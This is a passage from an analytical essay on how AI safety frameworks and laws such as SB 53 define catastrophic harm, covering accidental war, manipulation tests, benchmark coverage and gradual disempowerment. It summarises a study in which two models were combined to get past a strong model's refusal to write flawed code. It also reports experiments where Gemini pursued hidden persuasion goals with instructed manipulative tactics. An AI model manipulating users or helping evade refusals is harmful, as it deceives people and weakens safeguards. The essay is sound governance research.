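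Testing the model alone could suggest that the risk had fallen when it had risen. Suppose a new version halves the rate of false alarms to 1%, and both governments trust it enough to remove review. An evaluation would correctly find that the model had become more accurate, even though the chance of war had risen from 0.2% to 2% a year.

Case D easily meets SB 53's casualty threshold and probably counts as one incident, and there is a fair argument that the model materially contributed to it. It fails mainly on the conduct requirement. The model made a mistake, which isn't murder on the better reading of the act, and it didn't evade control, because the governments chose to stop checking it. The phrase "expert-level assistance" in releasing a weapon seems to describe help for someone trying to release one, though a lawyer could argue that it covers an alarm that triggers a nuclear launch.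 If the United States ran the system lawfully, the exclusion for federal activity would apply anyway.

Accidental war is also arguably not net new under OpenAI's criteria, because it was possible long before frontier AI. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Read literally, the criterion depends on what was possible, not on how likely it was. But OpenAI doesn't always read it so strictly, since its High threshold in biology concerns more frequent attacks with known agents. If an increase in likelihood is enough for terrorism, it should be enough for accidental war.

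### Models tested one at a time

Models can also interact with each other, as the people in Case D do. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, criticized Anthropic's first policy for treating individual models as the possible trigger of a catastrophe. She argued that a family of models could together exceed a risk threshold even if each model was below it. She also objected to requiring direct causation, because AI could contribute to a war indirectly by starting an arms race.

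One of her examples is an attacker who combines models that are each safe alone. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). A strong model would refuse to write code with a deliberate security flaw, and a weaker model would agree but lacked the skill. When the strong model wrote sound code and the weaker one then added the flaw, the combination succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone exceeded 3%. Both models are but-for causes, so a causal condition would not exclude the harm, but testing either model alone would miss it.

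Harmless rules can also combine badly without an attacker. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers on Amazon offering a textbook on flies for more than $1 million. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. A tester who checked either program against a fixed price would have found nothing wrong. But together the two programs multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.27, or about 1.27, in every round, until the book, which nobody bought, was listed for more than $23 million.

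Kasirzadeh suggests building simulators of how models interact, but warns that the simulated results might not carry over to the real world. The number of possible model combinations is also a serious obstacle. Twenty models form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even before counting the different tools and instructions that customers give them. Developers would have to choose a few combinations that seem likely or especially dangerous, and would miss some.

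### What a developer can control

The natural objection is that a developer should be responsible only for what it can control. It can train its model to refuse, restrict who uses it, or delay its release, but it can't inspect a rival's unreleased model or make two governments trust each other. A software company's assessment of an arms race might be little better than guesswork, and it could take staff away from testing for problems the company can fix.

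In 2025, OpenAI used a related argument when it decided not to track persuasion. It wrote that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. OpenAI continued to work on the problem by other means, including rules against political manipulation. But the need for a societal solution is a reason for others to act as well, and does not affect how grave the harm is.

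The best reply is that assessing a risk differs from assigning blame for it. Chockler and Halpern formally distinguish blame, which depends on what someone could reasonably have believed at the time, from responsibility, which depends on what actually happened. A developer that had good reason to think only two others were using the payment network would have expected a load of 75 and no collapse. It deserves no blame, although its degree of responsibility is 1/2. An assessment made in advance could have revealed the danger without determining the developer's blame or responsibility.

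US regulators have tried this separation. A 1978 regulation required federal agencies to consider a project's cumulative impact, meaning its effects added to those of other past, present and foreseeable projects, whoever carried them out. An agency could count a neighboring factory's pollution without accepting blame for it. The practice also led to long documents and many lawsuits. In 2025 the White House withdrew the regulation, and the Supreme Court held that an agency approving a railway in Utah did not have to assess the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage, partly because these were separate projects over which the agency had no authority. That reasoning is close to the developers' objection.

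The objection is much stronger against making a developer pay for everyone's contribution than against asking it to describe its own. A developer in the payment network can measure the 25 that its agents add, even if it knows nothing about the other four developers. Someone else then has to collect and add the five figures. SB 53 has the state combine reports of past incidents, but it assigns nobody to combine the developers' risk assessments.

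## Measurability and what evaluations test

Evaluations narrow a risk assessment further than its definition of harm does, because they test for only some of the harms the definition covers. A harm can meet every condition in the definition and still not affect the decision to release a model, because nobody has a test for it. Risk managers in other fields also study a system's likely effects on people and society, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that frontier AI developers rely mostly on tests of what a model can do.

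### From test score to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes testability a condition for tracking a risk. Its "measurable" criterion, one of five, requires tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". The test score must therefore reflect what the model can do, and those capabilities must reflect how much danger the model adds.

For each tracked capability, OpenAI describes a threshold in words, such as giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It then chooses automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached the threshold. An internal group of leaders reviews the results and can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold and needs safeguards, or that it hasn't, or ask for slower work such as laboratory studies.

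Evaluations may cover only part of the risk category they are used to assess. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons together but uses its biological tests as the indicator for both, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. Those tests might not flag a model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology.

### Whether a risk should have to be measurable

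The practical case for the criterion is that a threshold nobody can measure can't trigger a safeguard. If a company promised not to release a model that "undermines democracy", its staff would have no score to check, and the decision would depend on the judgment of people under pressure to ship.

A poor test can be almost as bad as none. In an invented example, 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 6 of them along with 30 of the 90 harmless ones. A company relying on this test would delay 30 harmless models and release 4 dangerous ones, each with a document showing that it had passed.

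Measurable thresholds also let outsiders check a company's conduct. In their December 2025 study of 12 company frameworks, Stelling and colleagues gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and they criticized thresholds that rest on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Because xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, they could also report that the company's Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for cybersecurity and that the final framework left the thresholds out.

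The argument against the measurability criterion is that it makes what counts as dangerous depend on what is easy to measure. Whether a good test exists depends on how advanced testing is, and grave harms aren't necessarily easier to test for than minor ones. The easiest things to test are skills that one model can show in a few hours on tasks with right answers, such as finding a flaw in a program. Effects that build up over years among millions of people are much harder to test. The criterion can also reinforce itself, since companies build tests for the risks they track and then don't track other risks because they have no tests for them.

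OpenAI's Research Categories are a reasonable answer to that last problem because OpenAI commits to developing tests for them, but the commitment covers only the capabilities on the list.

The practical argument also assumes that a company will treat a model as safe until a test shows otherwise. In its governance framework, OpenAI says it has done the opposite, treating models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out, even with no direct evidence that they had. Under that rule, a missing test leads to more caution. A company that applied the rule to every conceivable harm could never release anything, but it could apply the rule to a few of the gravest harms.

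### How manipulation left and came back

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework, from December 2023, and had tests that could measure it to some extent. In 2024 it rated its o1 model a Medium risk for persuasion and reported that the model's arguments were more persuasive than those of roughly 80% to 90% of human writers on a Reddit debating forum.

When OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category in April 2025, it didn't say which criterion persuasion had failed. Its explanation refers to the definition of severe harm, so the problem may have been severity, since a rigged election doesn't have to kill anyone or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The problem may also have been measurability, because the ability to win arguments on Reddit doesn't closely track the ability to swing an election.

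OpenAI's reason for excluding persuasion determines what would bring it back. If persuasion didn't meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, better tests would make no difference. If the problem was measurability, a Research Category would have been the natural place for persuasion, but OpenAI didn't put it there either. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Meta both publish criteria for including risks without explaining why the excluded risks fail them.

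OpenAI brought manipulation back as a category in its May 2026 governance framework, presumably because the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess it. But OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three categories, and it relies mainly on monitoring after release for manipulation.

Monitoring can catch a campaign whose messages would each look harmless in a test. But it begins only once people can use the model, and OpenAI can't monitor what they do with a competitor's model or one they run on their own computers. Monitoring also doesn't set a level of manipulative ability at which OpenAI would withhold a model.

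Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does set such a level. A model reaches that level if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to the point where one could reasonably expect severe additional harm.

| Framework | Status of manipulation | Capability threshold that could delay a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first *Preparedness Framework*, December 2023 | Tracked, as persuasion | Yes |
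| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* version 2, April 2025 | Dropped | No |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Included, exploratory | No |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Included, exploratory | Yes |

Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold still leaves out a good deal. In April 2026 the company added lower levels, for significant but not severe harm, to its weapons and misalignment categories but not to manipulation. Since Google DeepMind treats a model below every level as an acceptable risk, a moderately manipulative model would pass. The threshold is also in the section on misuse, so it fits a propagandist better than a chatbot that shifts its users' politics without anyone intending it.

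### Testing manipulation on people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tests for such manipulation. The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, on public policy, investing and dietary supplements. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, either chatted with Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided information cards, and then rated their view again. They also chose whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

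The model had a hidden goal in every chat. In about half the chats, it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. On public policy, 30.3% of its responses contained such tactics with those instructions and 8.8% without them. Yet the model was about equally successful at changing people's minds in both cases, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Counting manipulative tactics in transcripts would be an easy test, but this evidence suggests it would be a poor measure of how much influence a model has.

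The model's influence in one setting also poorly predicted its influence in another. The model was most effective on investing and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. Every measure in every subject differed between at least two of the countries, and India usually differed from the other two.

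Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found something similar without human participants. They tested six models on 13,590 scenarios in six environments, including negotiations and office-style tasks, and ranked the models in each environment by how often they manipulated. The average correlation between the rankings from two environments was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. With only six models, any one correlation is unreliable, but an average this low over 15 pairs of environments gives little support to the idea that one test could rank models by a general tendency to manipulate.

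Manipulation therefore seems measurable, though not with a single score. A developer could set separate thresholds for finance, health and politics in each large market, which would be expensive but possible. Linking capability to severe harm is harder. Akbulut and colleagues couldn't ethically cause real damage, so they measured movements on a scale and decisions about a few dollars. Their measure of influence also counts people whom the model persuaded with honest arguments. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the work, King (2026) cautions that behavior in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behavior outside it.

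### What studies of coverage found

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked how well public benchmarks match the risks in the EU Code. They had a language model label 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by which of the Code's capabilities and tendencies each question tested. The labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

| What the questions test | Number of questions |
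|---|---|
| Tendency to state falsehoods (hallucination) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, test harmful manipulation itself, although Prandi and colleagues put its coverage at 88.2%, by far the highest of the Code's four named risks. The 88.2% figure is misleading because it consists almost entirely of questions about hallucination and bias, which the researchers treated as components of manipulation. It also adds up labels, so a question with two labels can count twice. A company that relied on it would be substituting hallucination and bias, which are easy to measure,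 for the manipulation risk it was supposed to assess.

Prandi and colleagues left out the specialized and often confidential evaluations that developers use to test for cyber and weapons capabilities, so the zeros don't show that these capabilities go untested. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a company can't meet the Code by reporting scores on well-known public benchmarks.

Company frameworks have a different gap, in how they connect capabilities to harms. Stelling and colleagues scored how well each company described the steps by which a model could lead to a catastrophe. Meta scored 41%, xAI 31%, and the other ten between 4% and 29%. No company published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were. Without that reasoning, an outsider can see that a model stayed below a threshold but can't judge whether the threshold is in the right place. Overall scores ranged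 from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall without new science. However, companies earn points for describing a process, so one with a badly chosen threshold could still score highly.

The broadest survey of the reports that developers publish with their models, often called system cards, covers social effects. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 release reports and 248 later sources from 0 to 3 for their detail on seven topics, including bias, privacy and energy use. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of that gap comes from the method, because the researchers found outside evaluations by searching for work on those topics.

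Reporting on energy use and emissions fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although developers had already shown that they could do it. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that offensive content gets more attention than the other topics partly because those are "nebulous and hard to measure". Difficulty of measurement is therefore an obstacle, but making a harm easier to measure doesn't guarantee that developers will evaluate it.

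Even this survey covers only the model itself. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of authority because these depend on how people use a model after release.

### From one model to a whole society

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) separates social effects traceable to particular AI systems from structural risks, which arise as AI reshapes institutions and incentives. A capability test reveals little about either, because it doesn't measure how many people will use the model, what rival models will do or how everyone else will respond.

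Suppose a test finds that a conversation with a model changes the vote of 2% of people. In an election with 10 million voters and a margin of 100,000, just over 50,000 people would have to switch sides to change the result. Every row below uses this 2% rate.

| Use of the model | Voters reached | Net votes switched |
|---|---|---|
| One campaign, small scale | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| One campaign, large scale | 4 million | 80,000 |
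| Two rival campaigns, large scale | 4 million each | About 0 |

The result changes only in the second row. In the third, the campaigns cancel each other out, but voters may end up trusting much less of what they read, and neither the test nor the vote count would show that loss of trust.

Field experiments can measure some of what the test leaves out. In an experiment with 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US congressional elections, researchers randomly varied who saw a message encouraging them to vote. They estimated that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their friends. A study of one person talking to one model would miss the second group. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their one-to-one design only partly addresses manipulation of groups or societies.

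Laboratory results can also overstate how well a model would persuade voters. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments on American election campaigns. Their best estimate was that contact such as mail, phone calls and canvassing had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. A model that changes opinions in a five-minute study might therefore change very few votes late in a campaign, when people have heard from both sides.

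Usage data can show who is affected. In 2025 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used automated tools to analyze nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and ran a four-week trial with about 1,000 people. They found that emotional engagement with the chatbot was rare overall and concentrated in a small group of heavy users, which an average across all users would have hidden. But usage data exist only after release, the developer controls access to them, and they don't record what users do after they close the chat.

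Field experiments also need people whom the technology hasn't reached. A developer could create a comparison group by releasing a model in some regions a few months before others. That might reveal a change in local news habits or hiring. It wouldn't help much with case E, in which firms and governments everywhere hand over their work to AI during the same 20 years. In that case, better scores on competence tests would give them more reason to do so.

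## Gradual disempowerment

Case E, in which firms and governments hand their work to AI until people can no longer change course, is a simple version of what researchers call gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could gradually lose their influence over society as AI takes over their roles in it, even if no AI system seizes power or disobeys anyone.

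### The argument

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on course partly by deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, the systems no longer need people, and people's deliberate choices lose force too.
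4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes the others harder to correct.
6. If they all drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. If that loss is permanent, it is an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends most on the claim that institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them. Suppose a government raises 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A strike by half the workforce would cost it 30% of its revenue. If AI did most of the work and wage taxes supplied only 6% of revenue, the same strike would cost it 3%.

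Governments have also needed people to carry out their orders. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The security forces held back, partly because many of their members didn't want to fire on their neighbors. Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces run by AI to be a much weaker check on a government.

Oil states offer a rough test of the claim, because a government that gets its money from oil needs its citizens' work less. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that, among 113 countries, those that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a much longer period, found that oil had not made them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. The evidence is mixed, and good institutions may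 outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them.

Wages give people influence over the economy as well as a living, because firms make what customers can pay for. Earlier machines pushed workers out of some jobs and into others that machines couldn't do, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI could do the new jobs as well. Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which has limited how harmful a successful idea could be. AI systems that write and recommend material, increasingly for each other, could spread ideas regardless of their effect on people.

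Each failure also weakens the usual remedy for another. If wages collapsed, voters could demand a tax on AI companies. But the companies could spend their profits on lobbying, the government might depend on them for most of its revenue, and voters might get their news about the tax from AI.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may be richer than ever, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need to live. Neither has to be permanent, so the last step, to permanent disempowerment, needs more support than the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanence as a separate condition, so people must lose meaningful influence and also never have a realistic way to regain it. This could happen even if they kept their votes and titles.

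### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, one abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects. The standard example is a superintelligent AI that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to do it. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions build up and interact until society is so fragile that a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from.

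Her example of accumulation is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and criminals break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people trust nobody and riot instead of cooperating, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

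Invented numbers make the effect of the build-up easier to see. Suppose a society can survive a shock of up to 100 points. Harms from AI lower that limit by 5 points a year, and repairs raise it by 2. After 16 years the limit is 52, so the society would survive a cyberattack of 50 points, but a year later the limit is 49 and the same attack would destroy it. An assessor who examined any single year would find a net loss of only 3 points.

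Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But connections also help societies recover. Several countries had vaccines within a year of the outbreak because scientists and manufacturers worked across borders. She also concedes that tracking how harms accumulate would require monitoring systems that don't exist yet, and leaves open where the critical thresholds lie.

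Whether a catastrophe has a triggering event matters for harm definitions. If a model carried out the cyberattack without supervision, SB 53 would probably cover it, but a developer could assess the attack and still overlook the preceding 16 years that made it fatal. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario doesn't need a triggering event, so a developer may have no final event to assess.

Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord as using "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event". In case E, the only event that could fit is the moment when recovery became impossible, and people might be unable to date it, even afterwards.

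### Case E, condition by condition

The table applies the conditions from earlier sections to case E. It assumes relative disempowerment, so nobody dies and the economy keeps growing.

| Condition | Does it exclude case E? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or property damage (SB 53) | Yes | Nobody dies, and influence is not property |
| Deaths or economic damage (*Preparedness Framework*) | Probably | Some people's losses are other people's gains |
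| Single incident (SB 53) | Yes | The change consists of countless decisions over 20 years |
| Listed conduct (SB 53) | Yes | There is no weapon, cyberattack or crime, and people hand over control willingly |
| Intent and oversight (SB 53) | No | These apply only to crimes and cyberattacks |
| Material contribution (SB 53) | Probably not | A leading developer's models would do a large share of the work |
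| But-for test (Anthropic, 2023) | Yes | If one developer withdrew, its rivals would supply the models |
| Net new (*Preparedness Framework*) | No | The tools of 2021 could not have replaced most human work |
| Measurable (*Preparedness Framework*) | Probably | Tests of competence don't show whether people will lose influence |
| Instantaneous or irremediable (*Preparedness Framework*) | No | By the end, people can't reverse the change |

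SB 53 excludes case E on three grounds, each sufficient on its own. The lack of a malicious actor is not one of them, because the law has no general requirement of intent.

OpenAI's severity criterion is harder to apply here than SB 53's. The US economy produces a little over $31 trillion a year, so each percentage point of national income that moved from workers to owners would cost workers more than $310 billion a year. That meets the threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars if an assessor counts only workers' losses. But "economic damage" more naturally means a loss to the whole economy, which would exclude a transfer.

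Absolute disempowerment would eventually meet any casualty threshold, because people who can't afford food die. But those deaths would come after people had lost the power to prevent them, so counting casualties would reveal the harm too late.

Case E comes closest to fitting the loss-of-control category in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and the EU's Code of Practice, but that category is about controlling a model. In case E, people might still be able to switch off any one model but be unable to cope without all of them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control at the scale of humanity more broadly, as the collective capacity to set and reset goals. It describes this capacity as often being lost through a build-up of small delegations, many of them rational, which fits case E well.

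Chin distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control and finds that developers typically test for the sudden kind, along with weapons and cyber offense. Evaluators would learn little from OpenAI's tiers for loss of control about a model that openly did whatever its users asked.

### Resistance and conflict

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues leave out the social mechanisms that usually redirect a new technology. He objects that all the feedback they describe makes matters worse, and that they treat the public as onlookers when in reality people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back.

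Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm laborers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He also expects countries to diverge. The EU's labor protections may soften job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how firms use AI, so uniform disempowerment worldwide seems unlikely to him. Warnings about disempowerment could also provoke the opposition that prevents it.

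Workers' resistance to machines has had mixed results. The Luddites lost after Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812 and the government sent thousands of troops. The Swing rioters did better. The courts imprisoned many of them or transported them to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale.

A harder problem for Jedlička is that strikes work when employers need the strikers. The writers won limits on AI after 148 days because the studios still needed scripts from them. If AI could have written the scripts, the studios could have waited out the strike. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while employers still depend on workers, but that is also when the harm is hardest to see.

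*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests why governments might miss that opportunity. Officials attend to visible crises, which take money and experts away from long-term work. Governments then delegate more decisions to AI and lose the staff who could have challenged it. In the paper's simulation, human capacity falls below the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not data on real governments, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show that it is likely.

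For a harm definition, Jedlička's critique matters mainly as an argument about how likely disempowerment is. He accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment, and that society could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it. An assessor who agreed with him would give case E a lower probability and add violent conflict to the list of outcomes, but neither change would justify leaving case E out.

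### Whether institutions will adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades and under human control. After a capability is invented, firms still have to build products, change how they work and satisfy regulators. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until about 40 years after the first power stations, because they had to redesign their factories first. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect many people to move into jobs directing and checking AI.

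Slow adoption protects much better against a sudden takeover than against case E, which takes 20 years anyway. It gives people more time to notice and respond, but institutions adapted to earlier technologies partly because workers could pressure them to. British factory workers won shorter hours, legal unions and eventually the vote while their employers depended on them.

The main disagreement is about how much valuable work people will continue to do better than AI. If checking AI remains skilled work, the people who do it will have bargaining power, and institutions will still need them. But if human checkers only add cost, each firm can save money by removing them. Adoption figures don't settle this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT less than three years after its release, but that figure doesn't distinguish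 people who ask it for recipes from firms that have used it to replace their accountants.

### The labor share and other indicators

Better evidence would come from tracking human influence directly. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics: AI's share of GDP, measured separately from labor's and capital's; how much of what people read and watch comes from AI; and AI's role in drafting and applying laws. These indicators mostly measure how much AI does, which can increase without people losing influence. For example, voters can still remove a city council that drafts its bylaws with AI.

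The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits, already exists as an official statistic. In US nonfarm businesses it fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026). This is the direction that the disempowerment argument predicts. However, several facts point to other causes:

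- **Timing.** The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). It has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, as a chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows. More than half of the fall since 2000 therefore came before modern chatbots existed.
- **Older economic changes.** Gregory Daco, an economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the recent productivity gains came from a decade of ordinary automation, tighter hiring and capital spending. Sunil (2026), in *US workers’ share of GDP falls to record low*, adds globalization and weaker unions.
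- **The pandemic.** JPMorgan's Michael Feroli, whom Phillips quotes, finds that returns on capital moved to a higher level after the pandemic than before it.
- **Measurement.** Statisticians have to guess how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work. In 2013 the economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin attributed about a third of the earlier decline to the way they did it.

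AI may still have contributed to the latest fall. Phillips notes that some researchers think it is already squeezing pay. Researchers could test this by checking whether the labor share has fallen fastest in the industries that use AI most, after allowing for trade and union membership. Kulveit and colleagues' US figure of about 60% comes from a different series, so comparing it with 52.8% would exaggerate the change.

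Even if AI caused labor's share of income to fall, the fall would be an imperfect measure of lost influence. People also have votes, and many own stock through their pensions. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, the labor share could drop to 20% while most people became richer and kept their political power. But they would then depend on continued payments from a government that no longer needed their work.

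Political scientists have tried to measure how much influence citizens have on policy. In a 2014 study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed US policy changes from 1981 to 2002 with what people at different incomes wanted. They found that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect on which changes were adopted, once they accounted for the preferences of the wealthy and of interest groups. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on most of the proposals, so average citizens often got what they wanted anyway. Repeating such a study every few years could show whether governments were becoming less responsive as they adopted AI. The 2014 finding also gives a reason to doubt the first step of the disempowerment argument, that institutions serve most people reasonably well today.

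### Disempowerment in conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment in individuals by analyzing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in December 2025. Anthropic led the study, and two of its authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They looked for three ways a chat might disempower someone. It could distort the person's beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or take over actions that ought to reflect their values. In one pattern, users asked what to text a romantic partner and sent the model's words unchanged. Because transcripts rarely reveal what a user truly values, the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant chats, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

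| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in chats about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in chats about software | Under 1% |

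These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first row would mean 76,000 severe cases. The researchers also examined over 500,000 chats that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, though it stayed below 10%. The researchers can't say why, but users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or a different group of people may have started leaving ratings.

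The precise figures warrant some caution. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

More importantly, the study measures something different from case E. It would not count someone as disempowered if they had accurate beliefs, judged by their own values and acted on them, even if they had no effect on how society runs. Sharma and colleagues draw the same distinction and call the loss of influence over society more permanent and structural. They suggest that the two could be connected if people who rely heavily on AI outcompete those who don't, because more of the economy's work would then express values that the people producing it don't hold.

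### Loss of influence by choice

People routinely let doctors, pilots and elected representatives make decisions for them. If most people came to prefer a life in which AI made the important decisions, calling the result a catastrophe would override their judgment of what is good for them. Sharma and colleagues accept part of this point. They don't treat deference as harmful in itself, and they don't think people lose power by forgetting how to navigate by the stars once they have GPS.

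The researchers' data on ratings give the objection only limited support. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to chats with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, but ratings were well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that the model drafted and immediately regretted it. Approval during a chat is therefore weak evidence that people will endorse the result later, although the researchers allow that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

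People can also choose each step without choosing the outcome. In case E, a firm may replace its staff because its rivals have, and a voter may support each new AI service without voting on the final arrangement. A patient can change doctors and an electorate can remove a government, but the people at the end of case E can't take back the power to decide, and those born during the 20 years never agreed to give it up.

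Irreversible choices aren't always harmful, though. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish its protection of human dignity, and few people think later generations are worse off for that. The protection leaves them free to decide most other things, whereas case E takes that freedom away. Someone who cared only about health and wealth might still accept the exchange in case E.

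An assessor therefore can't classify case E without deciding whose influence matters, and which kinds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges this. It represents human agency as a number from 0 to 1 but leaves open how influence is divided among people, so a country where one ruler makes every decision might score as highly as a democracy.

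## How harm definitions could cover more and stay workable

Legislators could close most of the gaps in a harm definition by deleting conditions, but they put the conditions there for a purpose. The general case for narrow definitions has four premises:

1. A law with penalties must give companies fair notice of what it requires.
2. Regulators have limited attention, and minor cases would use it up.
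3. Vague duties lead companies to report too much or to comply only on paper.
4. Narrow bills pass where broad ones fail.

### How well the premises hold up

The US Constitution requires fair notice, so it bars penalties under laws too vague for people to follow. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause in a sentencing law for vagueness. The law listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, and the clause added any crime that "otherwise" created a serious risk of injury. The Court had tried to interpret the clause in four earlier cases. SB 1047 similarly named specific harms and then added "other grave harms".

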